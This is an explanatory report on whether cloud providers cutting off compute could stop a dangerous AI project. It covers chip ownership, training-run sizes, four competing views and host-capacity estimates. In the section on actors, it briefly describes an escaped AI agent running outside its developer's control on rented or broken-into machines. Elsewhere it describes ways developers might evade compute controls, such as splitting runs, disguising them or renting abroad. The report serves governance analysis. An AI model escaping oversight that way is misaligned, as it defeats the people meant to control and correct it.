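# Could cutting off cloud computing stop a dangerous AI project?

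## What a cloud cutoff is and what it would have to stop

If an AI company is training its largest model on tens of thousands of another firm's chips and that firm ends its access halfway through, the company cannot continue training until it finds other chips. It keeps its staff, its money and, if it was careful, a saved copy of the half-trained model.

In a *cloud cutoff*, a provider refuses, suspends or terminates a customer's access to rented computing power, either by choice or because a government has ordered it to. Cutoffs look like a way to stop a dangerous AI project because the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing power, or *compute* (the word also covers the chips that supply it), and a small number of firms own most of it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains why compute is easier to control than the other things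 an AI developer needs. Chips are physical goods, so someone can count them and deny a user access to them, and a large training run uses so many that it is hard to hide. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold, since anyone with a copy can make another.

At least one provider has already talked about using this power. In May 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX leased a very large data center to Anthropic, which develops Claude, a competitor to SpaceX's Grok. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the contract contains any such clause. Gene Munster, an investor interviewed for the article, thought the wording mattered less than who would apply it, given how often Musk changes his mind. Who gets to call a project dangerous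 is a serious but separate dispute, so this section assumes the project is dangerous and considers whether cutting it off would stop it.

### Training, weights and chips

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, which are roughly random when training starts. The computer uses them to make predictions about a batch of data, measures how wrong the predictions were, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next batch. From time to time, the developer saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the partly trained model, so that the developer can resume training after a breakdown or after losing its cloud provider. Running the trained model to answer questions or do work is called *inference*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can do this, and it takes far fewer chips than training did.

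The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which the law-firm blog Inside Privacy summarized. The time a run takes follows from simple division:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. One H100 would take about 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and 30,000 of them would take about three months. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity. A *frontier-scale run* uses about as much compute as the largest runs of its time, so the threshold rises as the leading labs buy more chips.

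Much of the difficulty in dividing the work is getting the chips to work together. Each chip handles its own slice of the data or its own part of the model, and the chips must combine their results before the weights can be updated and the next step can begin. A run repeats this exchange many times, so slow connections leave very expensive chips idle for most of the day. Developers therefore train on a *cluster*, a group of computers with fast links between them, inside a *data center* that supplies the power and cooling. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that large training runs needed chips in the same physical place.

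SpaceX ran into this problem with Colossus 1, a data center with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips that it later leased to Anthropic. When SpaceX tried to link the site to its other data centers, it met delays on the connections and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). (Roytburg gives a more commercial reason for the lease, that Grok had too few users to fill the data center. Both may be true.) So an owner's total number of chips can overstate the size of the training run it could host. *Decentralized training* is an attempt to get around this constraint by training one model on machines at many sites joined by ordinary internet connections.

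### Who owns the chips and who rents them

The largest owners of data centers are the *hyperscalers*: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that these five held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta is included because of its size, though it mainly uses its chips itself. The *neoclouds* are smaller, newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

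Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Epoch AI has described OpenAI and Anthropic as almost entirely dependent on the hyperscalers. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also compete with Anthropic, have invested in it and buy its products, and Anthropic warned investors that they might put their own need for compute first.

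Some firms both train AI models and rent out compute. In its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX described training its next model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II site while renting out capacity there. To a customer who has been refused service, an owner's total compute matters less than its *spare capacity*, the compute it could soon provide to a new customer. A company with a million chips has no spare capacity if all of them are busy or promised to others.

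### Four ways to cut a customer off

The mildest step a provider can take is to refuse a new customer. This breaks no contract and interrupts no work, but the provider has to know who the customer is. *Know-your-customer rules* would require providers to identify their customers and, in some proposals, to report very large uses. Heim, Fist and colleagues thought that providers could probably use technical and billing data, most of which they already collect, to tell a big training run from inference and estimate how much compute it had used. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers could not check what data a model had trained on or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. A provider can therefore notice a very large training run, but will usually need someone else to tell it that the run is dangerous.

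Suspending an account is faster and more disruptive. The standard customer agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives some idea of the powers a provider reserves when it writes the terms alone, though a frontier lab negotiates its own contract and may well get better terms. AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party, or could expose AWS or others to liability. A dangerous AI project would probably meet one of those conditions. AWS may close the account permanently if the customer doesn't fix the problem within 30 days, or if no fix is possible.

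Under the same agreement, AWS can also drop a customer for any reason, without accusing it of wrongdoing, by giving 30 days' notice. Large leases can take longer to end. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter that compared the two companies' filings, found that either party can leave on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that run to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. The earliest exits are therefore in early April and at the end of May. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was so scarce. The same scarcity would make the capacity hard for Anthropic to replace. A later issue, *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), pointed out that the SpaceX supply could end before the capacity meant to replace it arrives.

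Notice also affects whether customers can retrieve their data. After an ordinary termination, AWS keeps the data for 30 days and lets customers who have paid their bills retrieve it. It makes no such promise when it closes an account for cause or to comply with a government's request. A lab that kept its only checkpoints with the provider could then lose months of work. A lab spending billions on a run would very likely have copies elsewhere and lose only access to the machines, so the harsher terms probably matter most to careless or small customers.

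A government order to all providers reaches further than the other acts. If one company refuses a project, the project can go to another, which may not know why it came. An order closes every domestic provider to the project at once, but not foreign ones. Heim, Fist and colleagues warned that without agreement among countries, AI work could move to places with laxer oversight. They also described measures short of a cutoff, such as slowing a customer's access or reducing its share of the chips during an investigation. A provider with doubts might well try those first.

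### What would count as success

People who disagree about whether a cutoff would "work" may have different results in mind. The most demanding standard is that it stops the project for good, so that nobody ever finishes the model. To meet it, the developer would have to keep failing to find a substitute, even as chips get cheaper and training methods improve.

A cutoff might instead delay the project. The developer finds another provider, moves its latest checkpoint and carries on, losing the weeks or months the move takes. Or it might shrink the project, if the developer can't find enough chips. With 3,000 chips in place of 30,000, the three-month run takes more than two and a half years. If the developer won't wait that long, it has to train with less compute and will usually get a weaker model. A weaker model is not always safe. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield gave the example of AlphaFold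 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than people could and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. They argued that compute controls suit risks from a few very large models but work poorly against small specialized ones.

The last possibility is that a cutoff pushes the project out of sight. When a refused project moves to another supplier, place or kind of hardware, the move is called *displacement*. Displacement does not always hide a project, since a lab that moves from Amazon to Google is as visible as before. But if the lab moves to a provider that keeps fewer records, or to one in a country that shares none, the authorities lose the billing data and usage logs they used to judge the size of the run. The project may also be slower there, in which case the cutoff would have delayed it, but the government could no longer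 tell by how much.

### Who would have to be stopped

How hard a project is to stop depends greatly on who runs it. A "determined" actor here is one that keeps trying after the first refusal. It spends what money it has, waits as long as it can, and breaks the law only as far as its position allows. Five kinds of actor differ enough in these respects to be treated separately.

| Actor | Money | Hardware | Time | Tolerance of legal risk |
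|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting lab | Hundreds of millions to tens of billions of dollars a year | Little of its own; leases from one or several suppliers | Months, before rivals and creditors catch up with it | Low |
| Owning lab | Tens of billions a year, often from other businesses | Its own data centers | Years | Low |
| State-backed developer | A government's budget | Domestic chips, plus what it can buy or rent abroad | Years | Low at home, high toward foreign law |
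| Small group with weights | Thousands to a few million dollars | A few machines, its own or rented | No deadline | Anything from none to very high |
| Escaped AI agent | Whatever it can earn or steal | None of its own | No deadline, but it needs a machine whenever it runs | Ordinary penalties hardly apply |

A cloud cutoff is best suited to labs that rent their computing power, and these labs vary widely in size. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX alone will cost it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. Anthropic is also setting up what Forlini's headline calls its own data centers, but other companies will secure the sites and the power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five-year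 leases. Anthropic will therefore depend less on its competitors but will still depend on landlords.

A lab that owns its main machines, such as Google or SpaceX, has no outside provider that could switch them off. Heim, Fist and colleagues counted such firms as compute providers to themselves, so that a company could not escape the rules by saying it had no customers. That lets a government regulate these labs, but a worried cloud company still can't shut down their main machines by refusing them service.

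When a state backs the developer, the government with the legal power to order its providers to stop is also paying for the work, so it is unlikely to use that power. Other governments must rely on denying the developer their own firms' chips and cloud services.

A small group with the weights of a finished model, which someone published, leaked or stole, may never train anything large. It needs only enough hardware to run the model or modify it a little. Such groups vary widely in how much legal risk they will tolerate, because they include both criminals and people who downloaded a model legally.

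An escaped AI agent is an AI system that keeps running outside its developer's control, on machines that it has rented or broken into. Heim, Fist and colleagues listed something similar, a worm-like AI system, among the things a provider might disable (a worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer). Such an agent has no office that authorities could raid or license they could revoke. But it is more exposed than the others in one respect, because a provider can stop a copy of it at once by shutting down the machine it runs on. The agent then keeps operating only if another copy is running somewhere else.

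## Four views on what a cutoff can achieve

Most of the argument about whether cloud cutoffs would work is between four views. The *backstop* view is that cloud providers can enforce rules on nearly everyone working at the frontier of AI. The *displacement* view is that a refused project moves somewhere harder to see. People who hold the *delay* view expect the project to survive but think the delay is worthwhile. Those who want *control further up* think that only governments that track the chips themselves, and check on one another, can stop a determined project. Few writers hold just one of these views, and the main backstop paper contains a fair summary of the case for displacement.

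### Backstop: providers can enforce the rules

The case begins with the cost of a data center. Tens of thousands of AI chips cost so much up front that many developers rent them instead. Large sites also cost less to run per chip, so a few companies now own most of the machines. A regulator would therefore have few cloud providers to deal with, and not many large customers either. Lennart Heim is the first author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, the main statement of the backstop view. In an interview quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, he guessed that probably fewer than 30 actors worldwide were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. Those runs cost a few million dollars. The leading labs now spend billions, so there are presumably even fewer customers at the very top.

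Governments already require airlines and banks to check who their customers are, keep records of them and sometimes refuse to serve them. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to take on four jobs of this kind. A provider would be a *securer*, guarding its customers' weights and trade secrets against theft. It would be a *record keeper*, storing data on who had used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to the people who made it. It would be a *verifier*, checking what customers said about their work, such as a developer's claim that it was training several small models rather than one big one. And it would be an *enforcer*, refusing, slowing or stopping the work of a customer that broke the rules. Cutoffs are part of enforcement, but they also depend on the records and checks.

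Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer "highly feasible" because providers control the hardware and already close accounts, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the rating. Heim and colleagues were much less confident that providers could shut down one particular model, which was not possible in 2024 unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data. The law was a bigger gap, because the US government had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and existing powers did not cover risky models developed in the US. Heim and colleagues wanted a new power to pause a run that used more compute than its developer had approval for, with a way to appeal.

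A developer might try to stay under the limit by splitting its run among several providers. Heim and colleagues thought this would be very hard at the frontier. Suppose the rules apply above 10^26 operations, slightly more than the largest existing models took, and a real improvement takes 10^27. To keep every share below the limit, the developer needs more than ten providers that can each supply nearly as much compute as the largest run so far, and there may not be that many. The developer could instead disguise the run as some other kind of work, but that wastes computing time, which is expensive at this scale. All of this depends on the limit staying close to the frontier, because a developer that can train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows has no need to split the run.

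Two kinds of actor would be hard to regulate under the paper's scheme. A company that owns its data centers has little reason to report itself, so regulators might have to inspect it directly and protect whistleblowers. Countries that refuse to supervise their providers might lose access to advanced chips, just as countries with lax money-laundering rules can lose access to the US banking system. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that restricting chips works only while the US and its allies lead in making them.

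Cloud providers may also be able to help after training. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) asked what a developer should do when a model already in public use turns out to be dangerous. It could block some users, cap how much anyone uses the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. All of these require the developer to control access, which it loses once someone publishes or steals the weights. An appendix therefore considers what cloud providers could do. Most large-scale use of AI models happens in their data centers, partly because big models need the memory of many chips and partly because large sites offer the cheapest computing. A provider could help to identify whoever was running a stolen model and then switch it off. The appendix compares this to authorities shutting down the server of an anonymous website that sells drugs. It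 draws heavily on unpublished work by Heim, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

Since then, much of the discussion has turned to China and national security. Janet Egan, one of Heim's co-authors, published *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In a June 2026 commentary, CNAS (2026) still called the cloud the primary platform for building frontier AI, and complained that US providers had no binding duty to verify their customers. On that account, two years after *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers were still keeping records largely for their own purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extends the backstop to a possible worldwide pause, during which providers would have to deny large amounts of compute to anyone without approval.

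### Displacement: the project goes where nobody is looking

A developer that loses its machines has a strong incentive to find others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about chips with tamper-resistant controls built in, argues that an actor willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move its work to chips without the controls. The same reasoning applies when one cloud provider enforces rules and another does not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states confidently that providers can close accounts, but it also lists two ways out. Customers can move to countries with less regulation, and developers can use their own machines, which a provider cannot control.

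Heim and colleagues thought some governments might even keep their rules loose to attract the business, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

Proponents of the displacement view add that a cutoff can not only fail but also leave everyone else worse off, because the provider that refuses a project can no longer observe it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative move AI work from places where someone can partly audit it to places where almost nobody can. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and his main subject is limits on *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download. But he draws much of his evidence from US controls on chip exports, which are closer to a cloud cutoff. In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers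 to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be around 5,000 chips, enough for a serious cluster but well short of a frontier-scale one.

Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. This is weaker support, since an office worker can easily open a banned chatbot, but a lab cannot easily replace 30,000 chips. He finds stronger support in a 2024 paper on compute governance, which he quotes. In it, Heim and others expected people short of chips to smuggle them, use chips outside the controls or rent from the cloud.

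The last of these has already happened. The US restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies rented the chips in other countries instead. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper on a bill that would extend export controls to rented compute, estimates that such rentals could raise the compute available to China by at least 60% in 2026.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, sets out both sides of whether to cut Chinese developers off from American clouds. Opponents of a cutoff point out that US surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means. US intelligence might therefore be able to watch a Chinese developer on an American cloud, and a cutoff would end that.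 Tan calls the value of this access an open question. He also suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries because Washington can collect less there, so the US may have already lost some of this access.

The opponents also worry that a cutoff would use up US leverage. A threat to cut off Chinese customers can restrain them only until the US carries it out. After that, they have a strong reason to build up their own chip industry, and the US has nothing left to threaten them with. Tan describes the threat as a lever that the government can pull only once. The government has since carried out at least part of the threat. A November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

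Gomes still wants to restrain dangerous projects, but with controls in the chips themselves. He also thinks that cheap, monitored cloud services would keep more of the work where auditors can see it, though he grants that people specifically trying to avoid oversight would leave anyway. Such services may therefore not help much with a determined project either.

### Delay: lost time is worth having

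Someone can accept most of the displacement argument and still favor a cutoff, because moving takes time. Suppose the provider ends the three-month run on 30,000 chips after 30 days, with 60 days of work remaining. The developer has a good checkpoint but needs a month to find and set up 15,000 chips elsewhere. At half the speed, the remaining work takes 120 days, so the model is ready on day 180 instead of day 90. The project still finishes elsewhere, which is the displacement view's main concern, but the cutoff has delayed the model by three months.

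The case for those three months appears mostly in works written to argue for something else. Heim and colleagues compared some of their milder measures to a bank holding a suspicious payment while it investigates. Such a hold is practical for people who are unsure how dangerous a project is. They can act sooner and on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need, because if they are wrong, the customer loses a few weeks and gets its machines back.

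Speed matters because some failures do their damage before people can meet to discuss them. O'Brien and colleagues cite a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 that cost it $440 million in under an hour. Financial markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, and the paper recommends that AI developers prepare to step in just as fast. It also uses an invented case to illustrate the purpose of a longer restriction. A company loosens the limits on how often customers can use its model, and AI agents built on the model are soon helping to destabilize a small country's government and steal chip designs. The company restores the limits for everyone except a few critical customers, such as emergency services. Finding the culprits and adding safeguards takes several months, after which the company lifts the limits again. Because the developer is restricting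 its own model, the example is little help in estimating how much time a cloud provider could gain against a customer that fights back. It does illustrate how a temporary restriction could succeed if people use the time to fix the problem.

Tan describes supporters of cloud controls who want to slow Chinese AI development so that the US keeps its lead. For them, a delay has value even if nobody uses it to make anything safer.

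A delay hurts some projects more than others. A lab that rents its computing could lose a generation of customers in three months, while a small group that already has the weights and owns a few suitable machines may be unaffected. Another problem for the delay view is that a cutoff may work only once. A government that uses its best threat to gain three months this year may have none left when three months would matter more.

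### Control further up: track the chips

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what governments would need to have in place if they one day decided that AI development had to stop or slow down. Much of his answer follows from the fact that training a model takes far more chips than running it. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run a copy. Governments could plausibly monitor every site with 10,000 chips, but monitoring every site with eight would be far more intrusive, so they have to act before training finishes.

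Afterward, ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem. Training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, along with a trail of checkpoints, and the weights of the best open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove to a suspicious rival that the last copy is gone. (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that special chips might one day stop weights from leaving approved machines, but Barnett warns that the developer itself might try to extract them, and would find it easier than an outsider would.)

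Preventing the training run means knowing where the chips are. A cloud provider knows about its own chips, but not about those that a company bought outright, that smugglers moved under false papers, or that an army keeps at a secret site. Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, and that a low percentage can mislead. If a dangerous run needs 30,000 chips, 30,000 untracked ones are enough, whether they are a tenth of the world's supply or a thousandth. New chips are easier to follow than old ones because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Even so, Barnett recommends first that governments find existing stockpiles of chips, and second that they keep the chip industry concentrated. If they later decided to restrain AI, they would gather large clusters into data centers that they could monitor.

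The remaining premise concerns rivals. A country that restrains only its own developers risks falling behind, so it probably won't restrain them for long unless it can see that its competitors are doing the same. Barnett therefore thinks lasting restraint has to include the US and China, each able to check on the other. He is somewhat encouraged by the START nuclear treaties, under which two governments that deeply distrusted each other accepted invasive inspections. If states didn't trust any monitoring technique enough, they could as a last resort switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, though this would also end the useful work the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explores a less drastic approach, ruling out machines too weak for a large training run and then checking the rest.

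Barnett would still use the cloud to keep AI chips in a few large buildings that a government can find. He would limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent instead, and he cites *Governing Through the Cloud* with approval on this point. In his scheme, providers mostly offer a convenient place to keep chips, and states decide whether to stop a project. Heim has also worked on agreements between states, as a co-author of a 2025 paper on verifying them that Barnett cites.

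This approach would impose heavy burdens. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett co-wrote, includes limits on sales of consumer hardware among its options. He says that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research, since better methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Nobody can know in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so he wants governments to begin before they are sure they need to.

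### The facts in dispute

The four views rest partly on different values, such as how much intrusion a government may impose to prevent a disaster, but much of the disagreement is about facts, some of which could weaken more than one view. If developers could train a frontier model on machines scattered across many small sites, neither cloud providers nor Barnett's inspectors would be able to see the work. He suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, which might restore some control but would be more intrusive. If foreign clouds have plenty of room for projects that American companies refuse, a cutoff by those companies alone looks futile. But if the foreign clouds run on chips that the US and its allies can withhold, the case for controlling chips gets stronger.

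| Question | One answer, and the view it favors | The other answer, and the view it favors |
|---|---|---|
| How many providers could host a frontier-scale run that another has refused? | Two or three, with little spare capacity: backstop | A dozen, with room to offer: displacement |
| How long does it take to restart a run on other machines? | Months: delay | Days: displacement |
| How much frontier work takes place in data centers that the developer owns? | Little: backstop | Most of it: control further up |
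| Can a refused project rent enough compute abroad or from Chinese clouds? | No: backstop | Yes: displacement, or control further up if those clouds depend on chips that other states can withhold |
| Can developers train a frontier model across many small or scattered machines? | No: backstop and control further up | Yes: displacement |
| Does a finished model need a large data center to do serious harm? | Yes: backstop, because a provider can still switch it off | No: control further up, because training is the last good chance to stop it |
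| What happened to customers that cloud providers cut off in the past? | They closed or stayed small: backstop | They came back: displacement if it took days, delay if it took months |
| Would providers refuse a dangerous project, and would they all refuse it? | Yes: backstop, even without new laws | No: control further up |
| If a government ordered every domestic provider to stop, would the project end? | Yes: backstop, with the law behind it | No, it would continue abroad or on its own chips: control further up |
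| What is a delay worth? | A lot, because someone can use the time: delay | Little, because rivals or cheaper methods soon make up for it: control further up |

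## How many providers could host a frontier training run that another has refused

A developer whose provider has thrown it out needs a certain number of chips in one place, so the number of possible hosts depends on how large the run is. The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak the developer achieves, and the time. For 100,000 H100-equivalents with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), that gives:

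100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

In September 2024, such a run would have used all of Colossus 1, then the largest AI data center in the world, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. A run of that size is no longer at the frontier. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run today takes nearly 5 × 10^27 operations. Little public data exists on the leading labs' recent runs, so this estimate could be far off.

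The number of chips also depends on how precisely they calculate. A peak of 10^15 operations a second is about right for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers (those stored as 16 binary digits). The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by that faster speed, 1,979 trillion operations a second. Repeating the Grok 4 run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100-equivalents with 16-bit numbers, or about 80,000 with 8-bit numbers.

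For a run at today's frontier, 500,000 chips seems a reasonable guess. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and dividing by five to remove one year of growth gives 500,000. In 90 days, that many chips would perform between 1.6 × 10^27 and 3.1 × 10^27 operations, depending on the number format. That is below the trend line but well above the compute used to train Grok 4. A refused developer might therefore need 160,000 chips to match the largest known run, or 500,000 to stay at the frontier.

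### From owners to sites

The world has plenty of chips for either run. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total would pass 50 million around the end of 2026, and the larger run would need about 1% of that total.

About seven companies own 500,000 or more: the five hyperscalers, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Google alone had around 5 million at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). CoreWeave is the least certain of the seven. Epoch AI credits it with 850 megawatts of active data centers, and if it gets as much computing out of a megawatt as OpenAI does, it has roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents. (Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's compute, so one or two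 of them might qualify by now.)

A large total is much less useful if the chips sit in dozens of buildings in different states. By Epoch AI's estimates at the end of November 2026, these were the five largest single sites:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Listed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | SpaceX, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
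| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Google is missing from the table, although it owns more AI compute than anyone else. In Epoch AI's site-by-site data, its largest site in mid-2026 was Pryor, Oklahoma, with about 310,000, and most of the others had between 50,000 and 220,000. Three of its sites, in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs, are close together and total about 380,000. If Google can train a single model across several sites, it belongs in the table.

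More companies can offer 160,000. Google qualifies easily. CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, had 130,000 in March 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 250,000 by the end of June. Fluidstack, another neocloud, was due to have 270,000 at its Lake Mariner site by the end of October. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, was due to have 250,000 in December. A DayOne site in Malaysia already had 280,000 in April, but Epoch AI does not say who owns the chips. Such projections have a mixed record. Abilene reached a million roughly on time, but Meta's Prometheus, which was due to pass a million in October, was still at 770,000 at the end of November.

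Epoch AI estimates even the figures for working sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same error applies to compute, Fairwater Atlanta might have 550,000 H100-equivalents or 1.1 million. Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem, since the tracked sites held only 44% of the world's AI compute in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI focuses its search on sites that will draw 100 megawatts or more, and smaller ones are harder to find, so any missing hosts are more likely to be able to offer 160,000 chips than 500,000.

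A site may also contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them, and an owner may divide a site among several customers.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the five best-equipped labs probably used less than half of it. These figures are compatible because the first counts chips by owner and the second by user. When OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's chips, they count toward Microsoft's share in the first figure and OpenAI's in the second.

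Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the newest estimates of use, which are for December 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceX 0.62 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the middle estimates add up to 6.1 million. The labs' share of the world's working chips depends on how many of the 20 million sold were already running. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million were running and the labs had 38% of them. If they take six months, about 12 million were running and the labs had 51%. The labs therefore probably had less than half, but this is not certain.

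Concentrated ownership makes a cutoff easier, as the backstop view holds, but the frontier labs use only a modest share of AI compute, which leaves a refused developer a lot of other compute to bid for. Most of that compute is already in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists some likely uses: smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, work in biology and video, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook or Google. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes companies paying to use its own Gemini models. An owner can give such chips to a refused developer only by taking them from work that someone already pays for or that sells advertisements.

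The pool of providers that could host such a run may also shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of working compute at the end of 2025, and both are growing faster than the industry. In an illustration from the same article, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute, increase it a third faster than everyone else each year, and have about 80% within five years. In that case, a refused developer's biggest rivals would already be using most of the chips it could ask for.

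### Who rents to outsiders

Meta doesn't count as a potential host because it has no cloud division, as Epoch AI points out. It has become a customer of Google's and CoreWeave's clouds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds, Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to serve cloud customers, and SpaceX now rents out part of the computing capacity it built for itself.

The research firm Gartner's 2026 comparison of cloud companies that sell computing for AI gives a rough upper limit on the number of established commercial hosts. It covers 17 companies, according to *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026* (Haranas, 2026). They include the four big American clouds, Alibaba and Tencent from China, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale. Gartner was advising ordinary businesses, most of which will never train a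 frontier model, and several of the 17 would struggle to host a frontier training run. Epoch AI's site-by-site table attributes no sites to Vultr, OVHcloud or Cloudflare, all of which are on Gartner's list.

### The neoclouds

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of neoclouds. Epoch AI names four major ones and adds that there are "at least dozens more". *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes a post in which Elon Musk puts the total above 200. The total matters a lot for a small group with a copy of a finished model, or for an escaped AI agent, because either would need only a few rented machines and could try another neocloud whenever one refused. Nearly all neoclouds, however, are too small to host a frontier training run.

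The larger neoclouds are less independent than they look. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the only user of CoreWeave's Helios site and of Nscale's site at Sines, in Portugal, and Microsoft provides its own customers with some of the compute it rents from neoclouds. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*). A neocloud with a customer of that size may have little compute left for anyone else, and it would probably hesitate to accept a developer that its main customer had just refused.

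Neoclouds also depend heavily on Nvidia. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* raised the question of how many young AI clouds "the market, and Nvidia" could support. If Nvidia objected to a customer, it could probably put pressure on dozens of neoclouds that need its next generation of chips. A refused developer that asks ten neoclouds may therefore not have ten independent chances of finding a host.

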